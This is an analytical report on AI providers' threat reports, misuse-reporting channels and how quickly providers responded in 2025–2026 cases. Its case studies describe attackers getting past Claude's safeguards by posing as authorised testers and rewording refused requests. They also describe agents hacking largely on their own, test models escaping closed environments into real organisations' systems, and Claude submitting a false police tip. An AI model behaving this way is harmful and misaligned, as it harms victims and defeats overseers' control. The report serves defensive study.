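*AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, by the research and advisory firm Forrester, blames the security industry for part of the cynicism about AI providers' threat reports. Forrester points out that security vendors usually admit to their own breaches only when forced to, and often share details only under confidentiality agreements. After years of this, practitioners assume that any disclosure is marketing. Forrester agrees that the AI providers' reports are marketing, since they are meant to show customers that the provider detected and stopped an attack. But it argues that security teams who dismiss the reports will miss early evidence of automated attacks that only the providers can see. It also thinks it is unfair to hold an AI company to the standards of the world's best security vendors.

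Forrester is right that a self-interested report can still be accurate and useful. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes failures that an advertisement would probably leave out. In one Chinese police case, Claude refused to write a surveillance report, but the user rephrased the request and got guidance naming ten private citizens for the authorities to "control". In a related case, Claude complied over many sessions and nothing stopped it. But Forrester's main argument also supports the critics' complaint, because if only the provider can see the evidence, no one else can check it.

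Tentler's doubt looks much weaker now that Cisco Talos has studied attackers' logs and Google has found an automated attack system on an exposed server. Neither finding confirms Anthropic's percentages for the 2025 campaign, which outsiders still cannot check.

### What a defender can use from a 2026 case

Anthropic's September 2026 report partly addresses the complaint about indicators, since four of its five cyber case studies include them. For the French advertising agency, Anthropic published a sample of the fake news sites and said the full list was available separately. In other cases, the "indicators" are descriptions. Those for a Chinese operation against religious groups include the kinds of people it targeted and the official vocabulary it used. Another AI company could look for that vocabulary in its customers' prompts, but a church trying to protect its network could do very little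 with it.

One of the more detailed cases, GTG-50014, involves several clusters of criminals. Anthropic suspects they are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals companies' data and threatens to leak it. A French speaker known as frkoo used ten rented cloud servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. Another program collected email addresses from organisations on the code-hosting site GitHub and supplied stolen GitHub access tokens. Together, the two operations provided the way in for most of the confirmed break-ins linked to frkoo.

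Frkoo searched the apps with TruffleHog, a free tool, so a company that makes apps can immediately run the same search on its own and cancel any keys it finds. Security teams can search their records for the attackers' IP addresses and for connections to the places where the attackers sent stolen data. They can also use the timings to decide how often to check for attacks. In one break-in, the criminals went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours, so a team that reads its alerts the next morning would be too late. In another, they used a victim's stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, which a customer could easily miss by checking AI usage only when the monthly bill arrives.

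A victim would have struggled to work out much of this alone. It might see somebody log in with a valid token, but it might not know that the token came from an app or that the same person had searched more than a million other apps.

The case study does not name the victims, which include a technology provider, an airline and an energy company. The criminals also took data belonging to roughly 200 customers of one software company and thousands of customers of another. Anthropic says it contacted victims but does not say whether anyone notified those customers, who cannot tell from the report that they were affected.

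The narrative also gives no dates for the break-ins. Dates matter when an investigator searches old records for an IP address, because cloud companies reassign addresses to new customers. An address the attacker used in March could belong to a harmless online shop by June.

The AI's role is still as hard to check as it was in 2025. Anthropic says that AI agents did nearly all the work when one affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. It does not give the commands or explain how it divided the work between the agents and the person directing them. Readers cannot learn much about uplift from the number of apps either, because once somebody has written a program to download apps and run TruffleHog on them, it can process a million without further help from a model.

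### Why published cases cannot show how common misuse is

Choosing cases because they are notable or novel, as Anthropic did, can make rare kinds of misuse look common. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 groups in a year, of which 10 work for governments and 990 are ordinary criminals. If it publishes eight of the government cases and two of the criminal ones, 80% of its published cases will involve governments, compared with 1% of the groups it banned.

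Choosing novel cases also distorts apparent trends. Anthropic says that AI directly carried out or coordinated the attacks in most of the cyber operations it described in September 2026, and that methods it first documented in November 2025 have spread to every type of attacker it investigated. Both statements may well be true of misuse in general, but a provider that prefers novel cases will stop writing about requests for help with phishing emails once they become familiar. Its reports would then show attackers giving AI increasing independence even if most attackers had not changed. Anthropic's dataset of 832 banned accounts has its own gaps, but it is a better guide to trends because it isn't limited to striking cases.

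The same caution applies to comparisons between models. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the cases involved Claude Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic points to safeguards as the reason the cyber attack cases didn't involve these models, and that may be right. But Fable 5 reached Amazon's Bedrock service only in June 2026, two thirds of the way through the period the report covers, so attackers had much less time to misuse it than the older models.

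A case can also be notable because it concerns the provider. One of the two campaigns in OpenAI's June report blamed AI data centres for rising electricity prices, and OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. Accounts connected to the other campaign, which OpenAI rated in Category One, spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI published both because of what they suggested about the operators' intentions. That is reasonable, but OpenAI has a direct interest in the debate about data centres, and the report is not evidence that much of the opposition to them comes from China.

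The selection gets harder to see once a report reaches the press. Kidwai (2026), in *Google Issues Ominous Warning*, covered Google's November findings under a headline saying that the era of autonomous attacks "has arrived". Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) promoted the same findings alongside a Google security product. A single well-documented attack is enough to show that AI can carry one out without human help, but a hospital or bank cannot use it to estimate what share of next year's attacks will be autonomous.

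OpenAI has published a rough estimate of how often scammers use ChatGPT. In October 2025 it said that people were using ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams millions of times a month, up to three times as often as they were using it for scams. If "millions" means at least two million and both figures count the same sort of use, scammers were using ChatGPT at least about 600,000 times a month. The true number could be much higher, because many of their requests are for translations or friendly messages that look innocent, and OpenAI can count only the ones it recognises.

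## Where can an outside researcher send a report?

An outsider who finds misuse that a provider has missed can choose among many forms and mailboxes, but providers set up most of them for other purposes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all take reports of software vulnerabilities, and they have other forms for harmful content or for attacks launched from their servers. A misuse report is about a person and the account they used, and few of the forms have an obvious place for that.

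### Channels for vulnerabilities and bypasses

The most developed channels are bug bounties, which pay researchers for finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic runs its bounty through HackerOne, which manages bounties for many businesses. Under Anthropic's rules of May 2026, a researcher has to provide steps that its staff can reproduce and a working demonstration of the attack. Anthropic promises to acknowledge each report within three business days. The bounty doesn't cover jailbreaks or harmful answers.

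OpenAI also pays for vulnerabilities, and in March OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that can cause harm but aren't ordinary security holes. It covers text planted by an attacker that hijacks someone else's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It also covers ways of evading a ban, so OpenAI may pay a researcher who discovers that banned users can get back in by changing one setting. But the programme has no category for reporting a particular banned user who has come back.

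Google's bounty programme for its AI products pays up to $20,000 for reports of attacks that change a victim's account or data, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The programme excludes jailbreaks because Google doesn't think rewards suit problems with content, which it asks people to report from inside the product.

Researchers who find a safeguard bypass therefore need a different channel, and Anthropic has several. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new "universal" jailbreak, one that works across many harmful questions, but researchers have to apply to join. Anyone can use a separate form to report universal jailbreaks that extract information about biological threats. A third channel, also on HackerOne, accepts reports of jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities in Claude Fable 5. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks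 from its public bounties but sometimes runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological weapons.

For everything else, Anthropic has a safety mailbox, but its pages give different addresses. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, lists "usersafety", while the newer bounty rules list "modelbugbounty". On both pages, Anthropic asks for enough detail to replicate the problem.

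### Channels for content and abuse

OpenAI's *Report Content* form is for "potential policy violations or illegal content", which sounds broad enough to include misuse of its models. It asks for links to the content, if they exist. OpenAI's reporting instructions cover ChatGPT conversations, shared links, customised chatbots and forum posts, but don't mention API accounts. Much of the misuse that security firms find goes through the API, where there is no page to link to.

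Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* links to a similar form for content that someone thinks Anthropic should remove or restrict. The French company Mistral AI, which releases many of its models' weights, also takes reports of content that is illegal, harmful or against its usage policy. According to Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content?*, reporting content gives the company the right to access it, including "your input and output". That wording suits a user who got a dangerous answer, but an investigator would usually be reporting somebody else's input and output.

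The Chinese provider DeepSeek's terms of use direct people with questions or feedback to a general contact. The company seems to expect some messages about misuse, because its privacy policy, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, covers personal data that people send about possible violations of its terms.

Microsoft and Google also have forms for reporting attacks that come from their cloud services, which are closer to what security firms are used to. Microsoft's *Abuse Report* page sorts reports by what the attacker did, such as guessing passwords, flooding a website with traffic or hosting malware. Most categories are for internet addresses or web links, and none is for API keys or model accounts. Even the "Responsible AI" category is for web links. Microsoft's *What's New in the MSRC Report Abuse Portal and API* (2024) explains that a report can list up to ten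 addresses or links but only one type of incident.

In the code of conduct for its AI services, Microsoft comes closest to asking for the evidence an investigator has. It tells customers who suspect abuse to include in their reports any service information returned with an API call and anything needed to verify the abuse. But the instructions are for customers, and Microsoft directs their reports to the same portal.

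Google's cloud abuse form accepts IP addresses, links and uploaded logs, and Google prefers a separate submission for each address. The page lists computing, storage and database services, but not Gemini. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* page explains how Google detects misuse of its models and how a suspended customer can appeal, but not how an outsider can report a customer.

Few of these channels come with a firm promise of a reply. OpenAI says that people who use its content form should receive confirmation. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* adds that the company reviews outside notices "as quickly as possible" and, "as appropriate", tells the sender whether it took action. Google promises a "prompt response" to reports sent through its form for abuse of its rented computers. Anthropic's three-day promise is more definite, but it applies to vulnerability reports,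 not to messages sent to its safety mailbox.

An investigator who knows someone at a provider can avoid the forms. Anthropic says it keeps channels open for researchers to raise concerns informally. A personal contact can look at the evidence before anyone has to categorize it. This probably helps large security firms most, since they are more likely to have worked with the provider.

### A survey of 12 reporting systems

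Longpre and colleagues compared 12 prominent systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Four belong to providers, two to OpenAI and one each to Anthropic and Google. The other eight accept reports about any company's AI. Five of these are at CISA, MITRE, Mozilla, the OECD and CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities. The other three are public databases of AI flaws and incidents.

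For each system, the researchers recorded what people could report, which questions the form included and what happened to the report afterwards. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Nine worked for AI developers, 14 were academics and four came from coordinating bodies. Some of the security researchers tried an early version of the survey team's reporting tool, using real flaws they had already found.

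Only 3 of the 12 systems let people report anonymously: Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database. Nine allow public disclosure, and eight share or coordinate reports with other organisations. OpenAI's content form, probably its best public channel for a misuse report, offers none of these options.

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors, even when those competitors' models might have the same weakness. The figure of eight may therefore make sharing sound more common than it is, because a company can coordinate with other organisations without passing reports to competitors. Anthropic's bounty rules, for example, let it give details of a vulnerability to third parties as needed to fix it.

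The forms range from 7 fields for OpenAI's vulnerability bounty to 53 for MITRE's, though not every field is required. A long form helps the recipient decide what to do, but people are less likely to finish it. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model's version and whether someone reached it through a website, the API or another company's product. But most systems have a field for the model's name and leave the rest to a general text box, if they collect it at all.

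Many of the AI researchers did not know about the existing channels, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's, or could not tell which one applied to a given flaw. Some had asked Longpre and colleagues where to report a flaw that affected several developers. AI researchers knew even less about CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE than software security experts did.

The survey does not report how many people were confused, and none of its expert groups consisted of security vendors or incident responders, who may know the coordinating bodies better. They would still have to work out which of a provider's channels takes evidence about an attacker, and the answer changes over time. The survey's reference list links to an Anthropic disclosure programme that the company has since closed and merged into its bounty. Many websites publish a small file that tells researchers where to report security problems. The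 only reporting contact in Anthropic's file is the HackerOne form, so an investigator who follows the usual practice of checking this file will end up at a programme for vulnerabilities.

### A hypothetical report about two providers

Suppose an investigator is helping an accounting firm after a break-in and finds logs on a server the attacker rented. The logs show that the attacker had Claude write a program to steal passwords, then had an OpenAI model sort the stolen files by how embarrassing they were. They contain the prompts, the times, the attacker's IP address and an API key for each provider.

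The table shows how the investigator would probably fare, going by the published rules.

| Channel | Would it take the logs? | What would be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bug bounty | No, because there is no vulnerability to reproduce | Everything, unless staff forward the report |
| Anthropic's safety mailbox | Probably, as a safety concern | Nothing, if the investigator knows what to include |
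| Anthropic's content form | In part, as output that breaks its policy | The link between the output and the break-in |
| OpenAI's two bounties | Only if the logs reveal a flaw, such as a way around bans | The attacker's identity and the rest of the attack |
| OpenAI's content form | Probably, as a policy violation | Possibly the key and times, since the form is built around content |
| OpenAI's encrypted incident report | Perhaps, if OpenAI counts this as a security incident | The investigator's control over how OpenAI uses the logs |
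| CERT/CC | No, unless the logs reveal a vulnerability | The evidence about the attacker |
| CISA | Yes, as a security incident | Time, since CISA cannot close either account |

The safety mailbox and the content form are the best choices here because both leave room for a written explanation, though the investigator would have to include the important details without being asked for them. OpenAI's encrypted channel would be a safer way to send a working API key and a victim's data, but OpenAI accepts information there only if the sender attaches no conditions. An investigator whose client wants a say in who sees the logs might not be able to agree to that.

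The investigator has to report to each provider separately, and Anthropic asks for this in its disclosure policy when a vulnerability affects several AI companies. If each provider gets only its own part of the logs, Anthropic learns about the password program and OpenAI learns about the sorted files, but neither learns that the same person did both. The investigator could send everything to both companies, but each would then receive the attacker's exchanges with a competitor's model, along with copies of the accounting firm's private files. OpenAI treats reports made through its content form as confidential between itself and the sender, which protects the firm but means the investigator can't count on OpenAI to tell Anthropic.

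The result would be little better if the model in the logs were Gemini. The investigator could submit the file through Google's cloud form. But the form is designed to find a machine that Google hosts, and the internet address in these logs belongs to a server the attacker rented elsewhere. If the model were an OpenAI model running on Microsoft's cloud, the investigator could follow Microsoft's instructions about API information but would then have to choose a portal category that doesn't quite fit.

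Most of these difficulties arise because the forms are for reporting a flaw in a system, not an actor. In the accounting firm's case there may be no flaw to reproduce. The useful facts are which accounts made the requests, when they made them and what happened to the victim.

### What the provider does with a report

A provider that receives a misuse report has to decide whether to trust the sender. A criminal could pose as a researcher to get a rival's account closed, or to find out what the provider knows. OpenAI forbids people from using its support channels to obtain information without authorisation. OpenAI and Anthropic may act against people who submit plainly unfounded notices. Anthropic says it may warn people who do this frequently and then stop processing their notices.

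Bug bounties have some ways to identify researchers. Anthropic requires researchers on HackerOne to create test accounts with a HackerOne email address and mark their requests with their HackerOne name, so its staff can tell which traffic is theirs. Someone who writes to a mailbox may have no such history. Staff can call a well-known security firm back on its public number, but they can't do this with an anonymous source inside a criminal group, who may have better evidence than the firm.

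A provider that can't verify who sent a report can still check the evidence in it. If the provider's records show a quoted prompt at the time the report gives, the sender has almost certainly seen real logs, though they might have obtained them by taking part in the attack.

The provider then has to match the evidence to an account. If the investigator has only an IP address, the provider also needs to know exactly when the attacker used it, including the time zone. Google's form for reporting abuse of its cloud servers requires the address, time and time zone. In other cases, the provider may have no record to match. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring* page, Google does not by default log prompts for abuse monitoring from customers with a particular kind of cloud contract, so even an exact copy of an attacker's prompt might not identify the account.

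Once the provider has found the account, it has to rule out legitimate security testing. Companies hire testers to break into their systems, and the testers' prompts can look just like an attacker's. Anthropic says that writing exploits and moving through a victim's network are part of security professionals' daily work but could do great harm, and that the difference lies in who is doing the work and who authorised it. The provider could ask the customer, as Google sometimes does about prompts its systems have flagged, but a guilty customer would lie and perhaps move to another account. The outside investigator can help a great deal by asking the victim, which knows whether it hired testers. In the hypothetical case, a statement from the accounting firm that it had not ordered a test might help the provider more than another hundred prompts.

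The provider can then warn the customer, limit the account or close it. OpenAI says it considers the law, the severity of the violation and whether the customer has broken the rules before. When Google warns a cloud customer that a key may have leaked, it leaves the customer to replace it. An attacker could keep using the old key until the customer does so, unless Google has blocked it.

The investigator will want to know what the provider found, particularly whether there are other victims. But the account may belong to an innocent customer whose key was stolen, and even a guilty customer's name, payment details and prompts are personal data that the provider can't freely share. The provider also can't be sure that the investigator isn't the attacker, and even confirming that a key still works would help a thief who has many keys to test. A provider could often say that it had found the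 account and acted, without saying whose it was. OpenAI's wording, "as appropriate", allows it to do this or to say nothing.

A provider may tell the reported customer more than it tells the researcher who sent the report. OpenAI says it will notify the owner of the content if it takes action. Google's form for reporting misuse of its rented computers says that Google withholds the sender's name and email address from the customer, but the form also has a separate section headed "Forwarded Information", which suggests that the customer may see what the sender writes there. Researchers should therefore assume that a detailed description could reach the attacker, and leave out anything that would identify the victim or show how much they know.

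### Reports made in bad faith

A valid report does not prove that its sender is honest. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate who claimed to have been paid bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 through HackerOne by two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. Anthropic calls the payments legitimate but reports them as the attacker's claim, and doesn't say whether the companies confirmed them.

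If the claim is true, the companies paid the person they were trying to keep out. The vulnerabilities could still have been real and worth fixing. A company that reads a technically sound report has little reason to suspect that its author also sent a ransom demand from another address.

Bounty rules forbid extortion. Anthropic doesn't allow researchers to demand payment as a condition of disclosure or to threaten to publish irresponsibly. Those who do lose its safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against them. OpenAI's 2024 bounty rules contain a similar exclusion. These rules work against someone who makes the threat in the report itself, but they wouldn't work against someone who files a polite report under one name and sends the threat under another.

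The same attacker also appeared to collect other people's bounty submissions and use them to study targets. Misuse reports carry the same risk. The investigator's logs would contain a working API key, a description of how the attacker got into the accounting firm and perhaps some of the stolen files. Anyone who broke into a provider's mailbox for such reports would get all of them.

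## How quickly have providers responded in public cases?

A provider that believes a misuse report can close an account within minutes, but outsiders can rarely tell how long it took. Published write-ups usually include the publication date and roughly when the attack began, but seldom the date the researcher told the provider. Without that date, outsiders can only use the others to estimate the maximum response time.

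### The dates that matter

A complete record of a case would have seven dates: the start of the abuse, its discovery, the notice to the provider, the provider's acknowledgement, the account closures, the notice to victims and the first publication.

A provider's response time runs from the researcher's notice to closure. The delay between discovery and notice depends on the researcher, who may spend weeks reading logs before contacting anyone. Victims wait from the day of discovery until the researcher or the provider warns them.

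The time between the start of an attack and its publication doesn't show how quickly the provider responded. Suppose an attacker starts using a model on January 1. A security firm finds the attacker's logs on March 1, tells the provider on March 20 and publishes on April 15. The provider closes the account on March 21, one day after hearing from the firm. A reader who knows only when the attack began and when the firm published sees a gap of about 15 weeks. The gap would be the same if the firm had told the provider on March 1 and the provider had taken almost three weeks to close the account.

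### The Mexican government agencies

Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, attackers used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into Mexican government systems. Gambit Security, the Israeli startup that exposed the campaign, counted nine affected institutions. Gambit's *Prevention has lost its edge. Resilience is the winning play* (2026) lists 195 million identities and tax records and 15.5 million vehicle registrations among the stolen data. Gambit believes a small group was responsible and no foreign government was behind it, but it has not identified anyone.

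The attackers told Claude they were taking part in a bug bounty. According to Claims Journal, an insurance news site, Claude objected when they also asked it to delete logs and hide the command history, because an honest tester would need those records. The attackers stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed set of instructions, which got past its safeguards. Gambit says this took about 40 minutes.

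The campaign was large enough to leave extensive records at both providers. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that the attackers sent more than 1,000 prompts, which led to more than 5,000 commands, and that Claude generated and ran about 75% of the remote hacking activity. The attackers also built a program that passed data from 305 government servers to an OpenAI model, which turned the data into 2,597 reports. They then gave these reports to Claude to help plan their next steps. Anthropic therefore had records of most of the hacking, and OpenAI had records of most of the data analysis.

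Claude refused some requests throughout the campaign. These refusals might have alerted Anthropic's staff weeks before anyone outside noticed the attack, but none of the published accounts shows that they did.

Gambit discovered the campaign while testing new ways to monitor hackers online. It found publicly accessible evidence of several recent or ongoing attacks, including long conversations with Claude about the Mexican systems. It then asked Dragos, a security firm that specialises in industrial equipment, to examine the attack on Monterrey's water utility.

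Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 files from that attack, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. The attackers got into the utility's office network in January 2026. Claude found a server that connected the office network to the industrial systems, identified it as important without being told, and tried a long list of passwords on it. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attackers reached the equipment itself. The utility still needed a quick warning, because the attackers already controlled much of its office network.

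Anthropic told reporters that it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. It also said that it uses examples of malicious activity to improve Claude, and that Claude Opus 4.6, then one of its latest models, included probes that can disrupt misuse. OpenAI said that it had also banned the attackers' accounts, and thanked Gambit for getting in touch. Those thanks are the only public acknowledgement of the report, and they show that Gambit had contacted OpenAI before the story appeared.

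OpenAI also said that it had identified the attackers' attempts to break its rules and that its models had refused to help. It did not say whether it noticed the attempts before Gambit wrote to it. The claim about refusals is hard to reconcile with the 2,597 reports, or with Gambit's finding that ChatGPT advised the attackers on moving between computers and on their chances of getting caught. Perhaps the models refused openly malicious requests and treated the rest as ordinary data analysis. If so, OpenAI's filters could have caught only the requests that the models refused.

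Gambit announced its findings on February 24, and the providers' statements appeared in the press the next day. The startup launched publicly and announced $61 million in funding at the same time, which gave it a commercial reason to publish then. Gambit left out the technical details and promised a full report after "responsible disclosure", another name for coordinated disclosure. It published the report on April 10, more than six weeks later.

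Holding back the details made sense because the attackers had exploited at least 20 vulnerabilities, and describing their methods could have helped someone else break into the same agencies. The providers had banned the accounts by the first announcement, so waiting the extra weeks probably protected the agencies more than it protected the providers.

It is less clear what the agencies knew. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach in recent months, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems. The tax authority and several local governments did not immediately comment. Mexican officials had announced in December that they were investigating breaches at public institutions, but those may have been unrelated. None of these accounts gives a date on which Gambit, Anthropic or OpenAI warned a particular agency. The denials could mean that an agency had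 not yet received the evidence, disagreed with Gambit's reading of the logs, or did not want to admit to a breach.

The published dates also support two different conclusions about how fast the providers acted. Dragos says Gambit recovered the material in late February. If Gambit first contacted the providers then, they banned the accounts within days, but the campaign had already ended.

However, Gambit may have found some of the conversations earlier. Claims Journal's February story describes about a month of activity starting in December, while later accounts describe a campaign that continued until mid-February. Gambit might have started with one set of logs and then recovered a much larger one. If so, Anthropic could have heard about the attackers while they were still active, and its bans could be why they stopped. Anthropic's statement that it "disrupted" the activity fits this version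 slightly better. The date of Gambit's first message to Anthropic would probably show which version is correct.

### The amateur who attacked 14 companies

In June 2026, news spread of an unskilled attacker who had used Claude Code and Codex to break into at least 14 companies. The evidence that exposed him came from a server's owner rather than from Anthropic or OpenAI. The attacker had taken over the server and was using it to attack others. Before cleaning it up, the owner downloaded the attacker's working folder and gave it to friends at OALABS, a group of malware researchers.

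The folder contained records of more than 1,000 sessions with the two agents, including the prompts, the tools the agents used and their refusals. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the attacker often gave Claude only a vague order to scout a target, and Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them and collected the data. After each break-in, Claude drafted a report estimating how much money the stolen data could make. The records do not show whether the attacker made any money from it.

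OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* counts only ten policy violations across all the sessions, nine from Claude and one from Codex. The attacker usually claimed to be doing an authorised test, and the researchers point out that a legitimate test and a ransomware attack often differ only in who pays for the report. When an agent refused, he reworded the request and emphasised the supposed test more.

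This attacker was much easier to identify than most because he asked Claude to edit his résumé, which gave his full name, location and education. He later confirmed his home internet address to Claude. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa. If Anthropic had examined the sessions, it could have found the same clues in its own records.

But the name on the account might have led Anthropic to the wrong person. The attacker broke into a software developer's server on February 2, 2026, and two weeks later copied everything on it, including the developer's Claude Code installation, to another machine. OALABS found that the developer and the attacker had both used this installation, so its records contained ordinary website design as well as break-ins. The folder also held archived copies of other people's Claude installations. A report to Anthropic could therefore have helped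 stop the attacks and warn several customers that someone had stolen their access.

OALABS received the folder and published its findings in the same month. Help Net Security covered them on June 17, about four months after the attacker copied the developer's server. Its article does not mention a notice to either provider, a closed account or a warning to the 14 companies, though OALABS may well have told some of them privately. The ten refusals could also have warned the providers, but there is no public sign that they led to an investigation.

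Reports on later cases have similar gaps. Cisco Talos's study of attackers' logs, made public in August, includes the French-speaking actor who stole passwords and keys from vulnerable websites. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) adds that this person scanned 9,180 machines and took credentials and source code from 54. Some of the other attackers appeared to be using AI accounts stolen from businesses. Axios does not mention whether Talos told the providers, the businesses or the owners of the 54 machines. Anthropic's September report on the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates confirms that the company contacted victims but does not give the dates.

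### The Hugging Face intrusion

In the best-documented case, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing its own models' hacking abilities when they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the platform that hosts open models. No customer was involved, so researchers had no malicious account to report, and OpenAI had to discover what its models had done and tell Hugging Face. The two companies still had to connect evidence from Hugging Face's systems with evidence from OpenAI's, as they would in a case of customer misuse.

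The models compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week and announced it on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI agents carried out the attack from start to finish, stealing credentials and moving through several internal systems. The company had closed the weaknesses, replaced the credentials it knew about and reported the incident to the police.

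It did not know which model the attacker had used. It thought the agents might be running on a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or on an open-weight model with none, so it couldn't tell which provider to notify, or whether there was one. Its public post served as a notice to all providers, but it did not include any technical traces that a provider could look up in its own records.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. Neither company realised that OpenAI's own models had carried out the attack. OpenAI's technical report does not suggest that they compared evidence at that point. OpenAI had no particular reason to suspect its models, nor did Hugging Face have one to ask about them.

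On July 19, OpenAI's security monitoring detected unusual activity in its research systems and linked it to one of the hacking tests. OpenAI says nothing yet pointed to Hugging Face. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that the models had stored in an account at another company, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials.

Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack. Its evidence also included the name of one of OpenAI's servers and the same storage account. A single match might have been a coincidence, since the credentials had been exposed on the internet, where others could have found them. With all three matches, the companies could be fairly confident that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 that its models were probably involved, and announced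 this publicly on July 21.

If Hugging Face had found the server name by July 17 and mentioned it to OpenAI, someone there might have recognised it and connected the two investigations up to three days sooner. The attack on Hugging Face had ended by then, but OpenAI did not stop the tests until after the alert on July 19. OpenAI acknowledges that some earlier signals could have led to a faster response.

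Other organisations waited longer for a full account. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on July 28 that its models had got into accounts at four services. OpenAI said it would notify the services' owners directly, so some of them may have learned about it more than a week after Hugging Face did. But the owner of a service may not be the person affected. The models had used an unsecured program run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, without breaking into Modal's own platform, so a useful warning had to reach that customer.

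### Refused help with the investigation

Hugging Face also complained that providers' safeguards had blocked part of its investigation. The attack had left more than 17,000 recorded events, and the company first tried to reconstruct what had happened using hosted models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. This required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

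Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. It says this let it do in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials and other sensitive evidence inside the company. Hugging Face did not ask providers to drop their safeguards, and said it was giving them feedback about the problem. It advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack.

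OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters, through a programme for trusted users, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Such access would have been more useful during the first week. A provider's safeguards may delay the reports it needs, because researchers who can't analyse an attack can't tell the provider much about it.

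The Record questions whether OpenAI would have identified the attack if Hugging Face had not found another model. OpenAI might have, because its own monitoring raised the alert on July 19. But the match the next day was possible because Hugging Face already knew which credentials the attacker had taken, and its staff would probably have needed longer to work that out without GLM-5.2.

### Warning others about a provider's own models

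In three other cases from 2026, a provider had to tell outsiders about something its own models had done. A provider running a test already has the account and the prompts, which an outsider may need to supply in cases of customer misuse. The provider has to notice that something went wrong, find out who was affected and contact them.

Anthropic began reviewing records of its hacking tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. It quickly found signs that Claude had reached the internet during tests that were supposed to be closed off, and stopped all such tests the same day. By July 24, it had identified three incidents in which Claude had got into real organisations' systems. On Monday, July 27, it contacted the three organisations, along with Irregular, the company that had helped run the tests. It managed to reach two of the organisations.

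Three days, including a weekend, is a fairly quick response. But the earliest incident happened in April, according to Fortune (2026), so Anthropic tried to notify at least one organisation roughly three to four months after the intrusion. Almost all of that delay came before Anthropic looked at its records, so an earlier review could have saved months. Sending notices faster would have saved a few days at most.

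The delay was similar after an OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not hear about it until September, two to four months later. Until then, the government could not check the effects for itself. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

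In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam, but a false tip can waste detectives' time or put an innocent person under suspicion, so the police need to know quickly that it is false. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The two months include both the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it then took to tell the police, so the delay is not comparable with the three days in the earlier case.

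### What the dates can show

In the table of cases, "not public" means there is no published date, and a dash marks a step that applies only to customer misuse. The last four rows concern providers' own models.

| Case | Abuse or intrusion began | Discovered | Provider notified | Provider acknowledged | Accounts closed | Victims notified | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SesameOp | Not public | July 2025 or later | Not public | Not public | Not public; by November 2025 | First victim was working with Microsoft; any others not public | November 2025 |
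| Mexican agencies | December 2025 | Late February 2026, perhaps earlier | Not public; by February 25 | By February 25 | Not public; by February 25 | Not public | February 24; full report April 10 |
| 14 companies | By February 2026 | Same month as publication | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | By June 17, 2026 |
| Talos's collected logs | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | August 2026 |
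| Hugging Face | July 11, 2026 | By Hugging Face, July 13–16; by OpenAI, July 20 | – | – | – | July 20 | July 16 by Hugging Face; July 21 by OpenAI |
| Anthropic's tests | April 2026 for the earliest | July 24 | – | – | – | July 27; two of three reached | By July 31 |
| Medicare portal | June 2026 | By September | – | – | – | September | By November 2026 |
| Philadelphia police | July 2026 | By September | – | – | – | About two months later | By October 2026 |

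Every case has at least an approximate publication date, but none of the four cases of customer misuse has an exact date for when the provider was notified. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate an average response time or say whether Anthropic responds faster than OpenAI.

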